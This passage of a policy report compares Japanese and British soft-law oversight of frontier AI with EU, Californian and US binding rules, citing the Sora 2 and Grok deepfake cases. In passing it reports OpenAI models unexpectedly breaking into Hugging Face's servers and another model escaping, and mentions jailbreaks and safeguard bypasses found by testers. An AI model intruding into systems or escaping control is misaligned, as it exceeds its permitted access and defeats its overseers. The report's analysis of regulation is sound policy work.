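Article 16 took effect on 4 June 2025, three months before the Act was fully in force. The Cabinet Office began using it without waiting for the Strategic Headquarters. In September it presented preliminary results from two studies, one on AI that generates fake sexual images of real people and the other on AI in hiring and staff appraisal.

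In the first study, the Cabinet Office examined the spread of sexual deepfakes, the apps that can make them and the harm to victims. It found that advances in AI had made such images easy to produce. A non-profit organisation had recorded a rising number of cases, and officials feared that the problem would grow. In the second study, officials found that Japanese companies could already buy AI systems to help with job interviews, pay decisions and staff assignments. Few employers used them yet, but officials expected more to.

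Both studies ended with a promise to keep monitoring their subjects with other ministries and to consider countermeasures. Such studies can help a government that knows little about a market, and officials can do much of the work without any one company's cooperation. But the deepfake study did not lead to a safeguard in time. About three months after the Cabinet Office warned that sexual deepfakes would probably spread, Grok's users were making them in enormous numbers.

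### Sora 2 and the request to OpenAI

After the Act came fully into force, the government's first public dispute with a frontier developer was about copyright. OpenAI released Sora 2, which makes videos with sound from a written description, on 30 September 2025. Users were soon making clips that closely resembled *Dragon Ball*, *Spirited Away* and other Japanese animation.

On 6 October the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI to take measures against copyright infringement, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for intellectual property strategy, announced the request four days later. Masaaki Taira, the digital minister, said on television that he wanted OpenAI to get rights holders' permission in advance instead of making them opt out, and to delete videos at their request (The Japan Times, 2025). He also wanted a way to pay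 them when their characters appeared.

These demands were much more specific than the AI Guidelines for Business, and outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had met them. But the government had no legal means of enforcing them, a point that heise online's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos* made about the AI Promotion Act. Rights holders could still sue under copyright law, but that was up to them and the courts.

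The request came from the government's intellectual property office, and the government seems to have held Article 16 in reserve. Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawyer and ruling-party member of parliament, suggested that the government could use it if the violations continued, according to The Decoder's *Japan warns OpenAI over Sora 2*. Shiozaki, by then a deputy minister at the Cabinet Office, opened the first meeting of the working group on revising the Act a year later.

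There is little evidence that the request changed what OpenAI did. Sam Altman, its chief executive, acknowledged the complaints and promised improvements on 4 October, two days before the Cabinet Office wrote to the company. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was still using an opt-out policy after the government's warning. The request may have encouraged the company to go further than it had planned, but the initial promise must have had another cause, such as public backlash or the risk of lawsuits.

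### Grok in Tokyo and London

The Grok case was more serious. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, puts the total at around 3 million sexualised images between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, or about 250,000 a day. About 23,000 of the images probably depicted children.

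British officials acted publicly within days. On 5 January, Reuters' *UK demands answers from Grok over AI misuse* (2026) reported that Ofcom had urgently contacted X and xAI to ask what they had done to meet their legal duties to protect British users. A week later, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether X had broken the Online Safety Act (Ofcom, 2026). Bloomberg's *Musk's X Probed by UK Over Grok's Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026) reported that X could face fines or restrictions on its service.

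xAI had already restricted image generation and editing in the week before 14 January. Late that day it announced that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The new block applied to all users of X, including those who paid for a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

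Japan's request became public two days later, on 16 January, when Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said that the Cabinet Office had asked X for immediate improvements and that X had not responded. She said the government would promptly examine all options, "including legal measures", if the situation did not improve (Reuters, *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images*, 2026). Officials had also sent X written questions about how it prevented deepfakes and other images that violated people's privacy or their rights over their own likeness, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026).

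| | Japan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The Cabinet Office | Ofcom |
| When the public knew | 16 January | 5 January for the first contact, 12 January for the formal investigation |
| What it asked of X | Immediate improvements and answers about its safeguards | An explanation of how it had met its legal duties |
| What might follow | Guidance under the AI Promotion Act, or unspecified legal measures | Fines or restrictions on the service |
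| Position after xAI's change | Still waiting for a reply on 16 January | Formal investigation continued |

The two governments asked for similar things but differed mainly in what they could do next. If X had ignored Japan's request, the government might have issued formal guidance under the AI law, according to a news agency report carried by Bernama. X could have ignored that guidance too, which is probably why Onoda mentioned legal measures so soon.

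Ofcom's powers were also useful after the change, because a company can announce a fix that works badly or that it later removes. On 15 January Ofcom welcomed the new restrictions but kept its investigation open, saying it still wanted to know what had gone wrong and what X was doing to fix it. Japanese officials were also considering whether X's measures were good enough, but they had to rely on X for information.

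Ofcom could act only because Grok was publishing its images on a social network, and the Online Safety Act gives social networks duties about illegal content. Some standalone chatbots fell outside the Act, as ministers acknowledged in February 2026. Ofcom might have had much less power over xAI if the company had not owned a social network.

### Why neither government can claim the credit

Britain and Japan were two of many governments putting pressure on X. In France, three ministers had alerted prosecutors to illegal content, and by 6 January the Paris prosecutor was widening an existing investigation of X, Fortune reported. Malaysia and Indonesia had banned Grok by 13 January, according to the OECD incident monitor's summary *AI Chatbot Grok Banned and Investigated After Generating Non-Consensual Sexual Images* (2026). California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January,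 the day xAI made its main change, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).

The European Commission also threatened that day to use its full enforcement powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, if the changes X had promised did not work (Reuters, *EU will carefully assess X's promised changes to Grok, spokesperson says*, 2026). It opened a formal inquiry on 26 January (Rankin, *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images*, 2026). xAI had made its change twelve days earlier, so the inquiry can't have caused it, but the prospect of one might have contributed.

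Ofcom opened its investigation two days before the change, so British influence is plausible. But the bans in Asia and the threats from Brussels came within the same fortnight, and xAI also had its reputation to consider, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which mattered most. A fair test would need some countries to apply pressure while others did not, and xAI to treat the two groups differently.

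X's restrictions come close to this in one respect. In Bernama's *Irish AI Minister Voices Concerns About X's Grok Tool* (2026), Niamh Smyth, Ireland's minister for AI, said X's executives had told her that the company had disabled the feature for removing clothing from pictures of people worldwide. They also told her that X would block the creation of images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only in places where this was illegal.

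The second restriction was to apply only where national law already prohibited such images, so a government's request alone would not have been enough. This is the best evidence in the case that hard law made a difference, though it shows only what X said it would do, not which regulator prompted the restriction.

X would very probably have introduced the worldwide block on undressing people, which also protected people in Japan, without the Japanese request. By mid-January it had much more to fear from governments that could fine it or cut off access to it. Japan may have added slightly to the pressure, particularly if its letter arrived before 14 January. X had not replied by 16 January, which suggests that answering the letter was not a priority.

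The Japanese request might have mattered more if Japan had been acting alone, because X would then have had to decide whether to change its product for a government that had no power to punish it. Neither the Grok case nor the Sora 2 case shows how a company would respond in that situation, because both companies had already announced changes or restrictions for other reasons by the time the requests became public.

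### The government's verdict on Article 16

The working group of seven outside experts that first met on 28 October 2026 was asked to review the whole system. Its chair is Jōji Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo. Two members, the lawyers Tonomura and Okada, had raised the possibility of regulating frontier models by law in their 2024 slides, so the group did not start with a presumption in favour of soft law.

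In the minutes, which do not name speakers, one member said that gathering information voluntarily under Article 16 worked in some areas but not others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). The minutes did not identify the areas, but officials' experience suggests one possible division. They could learn about the market for hiring software without relying on any particular company, whereas only X could tell them how its safeguards worked.

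The outline of 18 November went further, stating that some businesses had not cooperated with investigations under Article 16. It does not name the businesses or, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun pointed out, identify the investigations. It also omits the number of companies the government approached, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate.

X may not have been one of the companies that failed to answer. It had not answered by 16 January, but it may have done so later, and officials may not have counted the January request as an Article 16 investigation. The deepfake study raises the possibility that the companies that failed to answer were sellers of apps for making sexual images. Such companies have an obvious reason to avoid government questions, and most are far from the frontier of AI. The outline's statement is therefore good evidence that Article 16 can fail to get answers, but weak evidence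 about how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind responds to it.

Officials who want new powers have a reason to emphasise that the old ones don't work. But the government had recently defended the Act as a good balance between innovation and safety, and had little to gain from admitting that companies were ignoring it. That makes the claim more credible, though it would be easier to judge if the Cabinet Office published how many requests it had sent and how many replies it had received.

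By keeping the names secret, the government also gave up the sanction that commentators had expected it to use. A company that refuses in private and expects ministers not to disclose it risks very little damage to its reputation, so both *p* and *s* in the earlier condition are close to zero. Officials may have had good reasons for discretion, such as keeping the companies willing to talk, but it makes Article 16 depend almost entirely on a company's willingness to help.

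### Asking before anyone is hurt

Article 16 has a further weakness for frontier models, because much of it deals with harm that has already happened. If a developer finds in testing that its next model can break into hospital networks, but nobody has used it to attack a hospital, the state has no infringement of rights to analyse. Yet the information would be most valuable at this point, while the developer can still add safeguards and hospitals can still repair their systems.

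The minutes of 28 October record that a member questioned whether the government could use Article 16 to seek a report when harm was only a possibility, since the article presupposes an infringement and isn't meant as a sanction. Another comment was that industry-specific laws mostly deal with how people use AI, leaving model development and testing without rules.

Ministers had earlier suggested a broader reading of Article 16. On 27 May 2025, the day before the Act passed, Toshiko Takeya, a member of parliament, asked whether it contained measures against AI-generated child pornography. Kiuchi replied that where existing law was hard to apply and people's rights were *at risk* of infringement, the government expected to investigate under Article 16 and give guidance. Kokkai Marugoto Navi, a website that indexes parliamentary debates, quotes the exchange.

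The text partly supports him. Officials may collect information on trends in AI whether or not anyone has been harmed, and may carry out other research that helps promote AI. They could therefore ask the developer in the example about its test results now. But they could not analyse the case as an infringement, and the developer could decline to answer or say the results were a trade secret. Clearer wording would settle what officials may ask, but still would not require anyone to answer.

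Acting after the first victims come forward can still protect later ones from images like those Grok produced, although Grok produced 3 million in 12 days, which left very little time. Waiting for a first case could be too late with a biological weapon, because that case could itself be a catastrophe.

The Online Safety Act does somewhat more to encourage precautions before harm occurs. Ofcom also opened its investigation after people had been hurt, but X already had a legal duty to protect its users from illegal content. Such a duty gives a company a reason to prepare, because a regulator may later ask what it did. Japan's Act requires developers to cooperate with the state but imposes no comparable duty to make their products safe.

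But the British law would not have helped the hospital either, because its duties concern content on online services. Before the model's release, UK AISI could test it only if the developer agreed.

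## How much of the restraint comes from other countries' laws

When X stopped Grok from undressing people in photographs, the change also protected people in Japan, although the Japanese government had no power to demand it. Safety frameworks and incident reports work in much the same way. OpenAI promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework, but California law now requires one, and EU law requires much of what goes into it. British and Japanese readers can use the framework whatever OpenAI's reasons for writing it, but they can't tell from the document which of these reasons mattered.

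This makes it hard to attribute a company's good conduct to soft law. If EU law already requires a company to do something, promising Britain or Japan the same thing adds almost no burden, so *c* in the earlier condition is close to zero and the promise may not change what the company does.

### Where the duties overlap

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four main duties for their developers: testing the model, reducing its risks, keeping it secure and reporting serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission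 published in July 2025, but the duties apply whether or not they sign it.

California's governor signed SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

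| Subject | EU AI Act | California | Voluntary counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Test the model, then assess and reduce its risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Seoul: publish a framework with thresholds |
| New models | Code signatories send the AI Office a report before the model goes on the market | Publish a summary of risk assessments by the day of release | Hiroshima: publish what the model can do and where it fails |
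| Incidents | Track and report serious ones | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Hiroshima: share information about incidents |
| Security | Protect the model against hackers and intruders | Describe in the framework how the company protects unreleased weights | Hiroshima: protect the weights |
| Models that are too dangerous | Restrict or withdraw one if the Commission requires it | Nothing beyond what the company's own framework says | Seoul: do not develop or deploy one |

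The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

European officials still prefer to start by talking. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers the "first tool of choice". These meetings may look much like the informal conversations that British and Japanese officials have with the same companies, but if a developer stops cooperating, the AI Office can demand documents or access to the model.

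California's law matters for the Seoul commitments because, unusually, it enforces promises that companies wrote for themselves. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, or for making a materially false statement about following it. The company may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, which is close to the escape clause in the Seoul text. In February 2026, a month or so after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, and nothing in the law required the company to keep it.

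### Which came first

Dates help separate the effects of voluntary promises from those of binding law, but only roughly, because companies can prepare for a law long before it takes effect.

| Practice | When developers adopted it | Voluntary promise | Binding duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2023, many others in 2025 | Seoul, May 2024, due by February 2025 | EU risk duties from August 2025, California from January 2026 |
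| Publishing safety results with a new model | Some by 2024, but Google was 22 days late with a model card in 2025 | Seoul, May 2024, with no deadline | California from January 2026 |
| Giving UK AISI a model before release | By April 2025 at the latest | Agreements with individual companies | None |

Neither the Seoul summit nor a law already in force can explain the earliest frameworks. Voluntary practice also influenced some laws. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but found that their reporting was not consistent enough. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law.

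The EU's code also had plenty of existing practice to build on. An Oxford study, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, went through the safety measures in a draft of the code and collected relevant passages from documents that more than a dozen companies had already published. It did not test whether the companies complied.

It is harder to tell why companies published frameworks in 2025. The EU had adopted its law the year before, and the duties under it began only six months after the Seoul deadline. A company that published in February 2025 may have been keeping its Seoul commitment, preparing for the EU law, or both.

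California's law, SB 53, could make more difference to the timing of safety reports. Google defended its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release experimental. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, whatever it calls the release, unless the access is mainly for development or testing. If a model large enough to be covered by the law were released in the same way today, its report would be due on the day of release. Comparing how late the same companies' reports were before and after January 2026 would be a good test of the law.

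Testing by UK AISI is the clearest case of a practice that soft law created. OpenAI named the institute among its outside testers in its Hiroshima report of April 2025, four months before the EU duties applied. California requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to involve any. The EU can demand access for its own evaluators, but not for Britain's. UK AISI's discovery of flaws in safeguards against biological misuse, and the repairs that followed, are therefore hard to attribute to either law.

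It is unclear how much California law contributed to OpenAI's pause of August 2026. If the framework that committed OpenAI to pausing is also the document California requires, the state could have fined the company for ignoring it. The threat of a $1 million penalty is very unlikely to have decided the matter for a company of that size. A lawsuit from the attorney general soon after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face might have worried it more.

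The law also does not fully explain why companies published accounts of their testing accidents that summer. California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm on a catastrophic scale, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. A break-in that hurt nobody might well fall outside it. The EU's duty to report serious incidents may have applied, but it requires a report to the AI Office, not a public one. Companies may have published because other people already knew about the accidents, or because they wanted to give their own account first.

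### What reaches Britain and Japan

Some benefits of foreign law reach Japan and the UK automatically. If a developer protects its model weights better to satisfy the EU, criminals will find it harder to steal them and use them against a hospital in Osaka. People in both countries can also read the framework that California makes a company publish.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. The office or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the law doesn't list foreign governments. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that doesn't name companies. UK AISI might therefore learn of an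 incident sooner from the developer than from California.

EU rules leave a similar gap, because signatories to the EU's Code of Practice send their most detailed model reports to the AI Office. Mistral, for example, may have given European regulators a report that British and Japanese officials have never seen.

Foreign regulators also look for the risks their own laws describe. The AI Act, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, defines systemic risk by its significant impact on the EU market. If a safeguard works in French and German but fails in Japanese, the failure could be a serious problem for Japan but a low priority for EU regulators. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm outside the state, but sets a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

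### Washington's control over access

The US government can constrain frontier developers more than the EU or California can, because it can stop American companies from supplying foreigners at all. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes a company statement that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer but kept its other models running.

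Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that the government cited a claimed jailbreak. *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), in the South China Morning Post, reports that two weeks later Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms again. Washington lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, SC Magazine UK reported.

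British and Japanese customers lost Fable 5 for 19 days, and their governments could do nothing to restore access. Key (2026) warned in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that if such blocks became frequent, British companies that build on American models would fall behind. Legion, a legal AI start-up, went to court because its developers in Canada had lost access.

The order may also have made the model safer. According to an earlier ITPro report, linked in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access to get the controls lifted. Customers in London and Tokyo presumably got the tighter safeguards too, but the offer of early access was to Washington. They also faced what Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*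 (2026) called a "volatile" approach that undercuts global safety and governance. A British company could plan much more easily around a stable rule, even a strict one.

The rest of American policy is formally voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. The White House also asked OpenAI that summer to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners it had approved, and OpenAI did so.

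On 29 September companies signed an accord with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord is formally voluntary, like the Seoul commitments, but the companies had seen the Commerce Department take two of Anthropic's models off the market, so they had more reason to take it seriously. If the audits are thorough, people in Britain and Japan will also benefit, though it is unclear whether officials there will see the findings.

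American policy has probably also reduced British testers' access to models. According to a Financial Times report summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI, although comparable American bodies had received it. British officials reportedly believed the company was deferring to the Trump administration. Anthropic did not explain its decision. UK AISI did receive GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, so American developers had not stopped providing access entirely. The White House's request to withhold three more models came three weeks later.

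Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, thinks this is only the start. He argues that the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset, and might see a British-led network of testing institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". That may be too pessimistic, since the US government soon reversed its September request. But an institute that exists to test American models can't rely on the companies' goodwill alone.

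Binding law did not get the EU earlier access. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and still did not have Mythos 5.1.

### Models that arrived late or not at all

Developers can also respond to a law by keeping a model out of the country that passed it. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2026) measured how often this happened across 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared release dates in the EU and the UK with those in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

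Developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK (about 26 models) and 11% in the EU (about 41). The study's total of 68 cases therefore apparently counts a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Meta had the highest rates, at about 15% in the UK and 26% in the EU.

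The main regulatory cause of delays was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Britain kept broadly the same rules after leaving the EU, but GovAI thinks Britain had fewer delays because EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to clarify them. Because Britain had a binding privacy law alongside its voluntary AI rules, the British figure doesn't show what happens under soft law alone.

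Smith cites these figures to criticise the British government's proposed powers over AI companies. They support her concern about regulatory friction in general but are weak evidence about safety rules. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. This finding offers limited reassurance, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the study and the Commission could not yet enforce them. A repeat of the study in 2027 would be much more informative.

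The delays were also less serious than they appear from the percentages. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a widely used capabilities index. The EU waited once, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, which arrived 71 days late, though European developers could build on the model from the first day. GovAI found no delays in the first five months of 2026 among publicly released models. It concluded that American security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

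The study can also be read as evidence that hard law constrains developers. It identifies dozens of cases where a binding rule probably delayed or prevented a release, whereas nobody has documented a British test or a Japanese guideline doing so. But the restraint was local: Americans got the models on time, just as X planned to block some Grok images only where they were illegal. A country can't count on a foreign law to protect its people if the developer can comply by leaving that foreign market or changing its product only there.

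### Free-riding and expertise

The view that Japan and the United Kingdom are free-riding fits the evidence fairly well for published reports and the protection of weights. The EU pays officials to draft and enforce rules and risks losing access to models, while people elsewhere get safer models without the expense or the risk. The view doesn't fit the British tests or the earliest frameworks, which companies wrote before either law applied.

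Countries with soft law also contribute expertise that the regulators enforcing binding rules lack. A regulator that receives a model report needs people who can judge whether the tests in it were any good. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the policy organisation Pour Demain that found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has begun to fill the gap with a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford.

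UK AISI already has experienced testers. Its April evaluation of Mythos showed other governments that the model could complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. When the institute's findings lead a company to repair a safeguard, Europeans and Americans benefit too. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considers the institute's overall capacity greater than its American counterpart's. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes Britain as a global leader in coordinating work on AI safety.

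The argument from expertise is much stronger for Britain than for Japan. Japan's main contribution is the Hiroshima Process, and there is no public record of Japan AISI testing a frontier model before release. For the most dangerous capabilities, Japan has so far depended mainly on companies' own caution and on what other governments require or discover.

British expertise and EU law can complement each other. UK AISI can find flaws that the EU may struggle to find, but it can't make a developer fix them, as the EU can. Developers would probably take a British test more seriously if they knew that European officials could act on the result. How often the institute shares its findings with the AI Office is not public.

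Britain and Japan can rely on foreign law with little effort, but the countries that passed it can change it without consulting them. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to curb the states' power to regulate AI.

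## The binding powers both governments drafted in 2026

By late November 2026 the British and Japanese governments were both drafting binding rules for frontier developers. British ministers had proposed a clause for a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament, and a Japanese government panel had outlined a bill to amend the AI Promotion Act. Both governments still had to work out important details, and neither had yet placed an enforceable duty on a developer.

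### From a promised AI bill to a cybersecurity clause

Labour promised in 2024 to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models, but Keir Starmer's government never introduced a bill to do it. In May 2026 the government's priority was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had carried over from the previous session. MLex's *UK cybersecurity reform imposing tighter rules to feature in new legislative agenda* (2026) reports the technology department's warning that AI was enabling cyberattacks at a speed and scale impossible a year earlier.

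The bill amends the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, which require essential services and some digital companies to protect their own systems. Its duties would therefore fall mostly on potential victims of an attack, such as hospitals, with no new duty for a company whose model helped the attacker. That May a parliamentarian asked whether ministers would change the bill to deal with AI. The minister replied that the government had included data centres in the bill because of the cyber risks and would "continue to keep that under review", according to the record on Westminster Brief.

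Members of both Houses tried to go further. Labour MP *Alex Sobel's amendment* would have allowed regulations to give ministers "last-resort powers" in an AI emergency. Ministers could have ordered the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in it. This would have let them stop a model, but probably only inside Britain. Shutting down a data centre in Slough would not have cut off British customers who were using the same model from one in Virginia.

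In the Lords, Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's definition of a digital service. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) describes this as a probe, meaning she wanted ministers to explain whether the definition already included large language models and chatbots. So in August 2026, it was still unclear whether the bill covered ChatGPT, even though it had been through the Commons.

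MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to 'hostile states' face UK block* (2026) describes a much stricter proposal, a list of amendments published on 24 August. Under these, regulated AI services would have to prove that they could neither carry out attacks nor support them. Taken literally, this would rule out every frontier model, since UK AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested. A workable version would set a minimum level of resistance, such as the number of hours an expert needs to break the safeguards, which UK AISI already measures.

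Ministers rejected amendments on AI in September. Yet in October the government tabled an amendment of its own.

The most likely reason for the change is that the institute lost access to several new models in September. The accidents of that summer probably mattered too, but ministers had turned the amendments down even after OpenAI announced the break-in at Hugging Face in August. The escape of another OpenAI model on 20 September might also have changed some minds.

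### A worldwide clause with the details to follow

The government's clause would reach AI companies anywhere in the world, according to Smith, who opposes it. Ministers presented it as protection against AI cyber threats and planned to follow it with a consultation and secondary legislation (regulations ministers make under powers in an Act). Until they publish those regulations, a developer can't work out the cost of compliance (*c* in the earlier condition) or of a breach (*s*).

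There is a good case for leaving technical details to regulations. Like guidelines, regulations are quicker to revise than an Act, but a court can enforce them.

The disadvantage is weaker scrutiny, because Parliament can normally accept or reject such regulations but not amend them. If ministers defined a frontier model too broadly, MPs would have to accept the flawed rule or go without one. Smith's complaint that Britain is seeking these powers "quietly" therefore has some merit, particularly as ministers added the clause late in the bill's passage. Parliament could limit the problem by using the Act itself to set the maximum penalty and the kinds of company covered, and leaving the tests to regulations.

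Smith also worries that developers would delay releasing new models in Britain. This could happen, although privacy law caused most of the delays documented so far.

Other critics want much more. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament, one speaker called for statutory principles, an officer responsible for AI in businesses, and labelling to help protect creative work. The speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". A clause about cyber threats would meet few of these demands. It would also be an awkward place for rules on biological weapons, because amendments must be relevant to the bill they amend.

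A month after the government tabled the clause, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a legal power to obtain models. This would give British testers access before release, but it would not require developers to disclose incidents. It also would not settle what happens when testers think a model is unsafe and its developer disagrees, since access alone, even for months, does not let testers delay a release.

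The power might not have helped in September 2026 either, when the White House had asked companies to withhold models from the institute. If British law had required the companies to hand over the models, they would have had to refuse one of the two governments. After the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic that summer, they would very likely have obeyed Washington.

A British duty would still have some value because it would put a refusal on record and give British officials something to negotiate with. But it would work best if the American government agreed not to block it, and a British statute can't secure that agreement.

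### What the Japanese working group proposed

Officials presented a draft at the second meeting of the Cabinet Office's working group on 11 November. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's summary, it had four elements: a duty to ensure safety, reports to the state, a power to make recommendations, and a power to issue orders backed by penalties. The outline of 18 November gave Japan AISI a larger role and distinguished between reports companies make after serious harm and answers they give when the government asks. By 27 November the government had the outline of a bill.

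Officials did all this in the 30 days after the group's first meeting, saving time by postponing the hardest parts. Nihon Jiji Shimbun pointed out that the outline of 18 November had no capability threshold, no type of penalty or maximum penalty, and no date for sending a bill to the Diet. The speed is therefore weak evidence against the argument that binding rules take too long to write.

The working group wanted to keep soft law for most purposes. It thought that regulating the development or use of AI as such would be inappropriate, and that existing laws and guidelines should continue to deal with most risks. The new duties would cover only AI that could seriously disrupt society, either because someone misused it for a cyberattack or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or because it behaved unexpectedly.

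This is narrow, but it partly fills a gap from 2025, when the government's experts listed no law that applied to people losing control of advanced AI. It is also broader than a British clause about cyber threats.

The new duties would apply to a company if its AI was capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm and people in Japan used it to a certain extent. The group thought foreign services that met both conditions should "naturally" be included. It was considering an exemption for AI whose specialised purpose makes it low-risk.

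The group was also reluctant to impose the same duties on companies that build on someone else's model. The travel company in the earlier example, which sells a holiday-booking agent, could therefore leave most of the work to the developer of the underlying model. In the British bank example, by contrast, regulators could act most easily against the bank.

According to a report by the news agency Kyodo, carried by the Chinese portal Sina, developers' obligations would include making their AI refuse questions about methods of cyberattack or the production of biological weapons, and preventing it from unexpectedly breaking into other companies' servers. OpenAI's models had unexpectedly broken into Hugging Face's servers a few months earlier. People who only use AI would face no penalties.

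No developer has made a model that always refuses, so the outcome would depend on which measures officials considered sufficient. The group proposed expanding Japan AISI's role, and *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute would test models' abilities and judge their safeguards. That would be a large step for a body that has mainly written guidance. If its judgements could lead to an order, developers might also show it less than they show UK AISI, whose findings have no legal consequences for them.

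### From an incident to a penalty

The working group proposed what it called indirect penalties. A company that built an unsafe model would commit an offence only if it then refused to do what the government told it to do.

Suppose criminals use a chatbot to shut down the computers of a hospital in Osaka. (The example is invented.) The procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. **Report.** The developer tells the government about the serious harm.
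2. **Questions.** Officials ask how the safeguards failed. If the developer refuses to answer, it can face a penalty at this point.
3. **Recommendation.** If officials find the safeguards inadequate, they recommend improvements.
4. **Order.** If the developer ignores the recommendation, the government orders it to make them.
5. **Penalty.** If it disobeys the order, the government can punish it.

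The 18 November outline is inconsistent about the third step. One passage proposes penalties for companies that ignore a recommendation, but the list of provisions mentions only reporting duties and orders. Jiji Press, in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, reports that the 27 November version would punish businesses that disobey orders, and Kyodo gives the same sequence.

The second step would be the clearest improvement on Article 16, under which some businesses had refused to cooperate. The working group called it indispensable for the government to be able to collect information quickly when serious harm had happened or might happen. If a model seemed able to hack into hospital systems, officials could therefore question its developer before anyone had used it that way, and the developer would have to reply.

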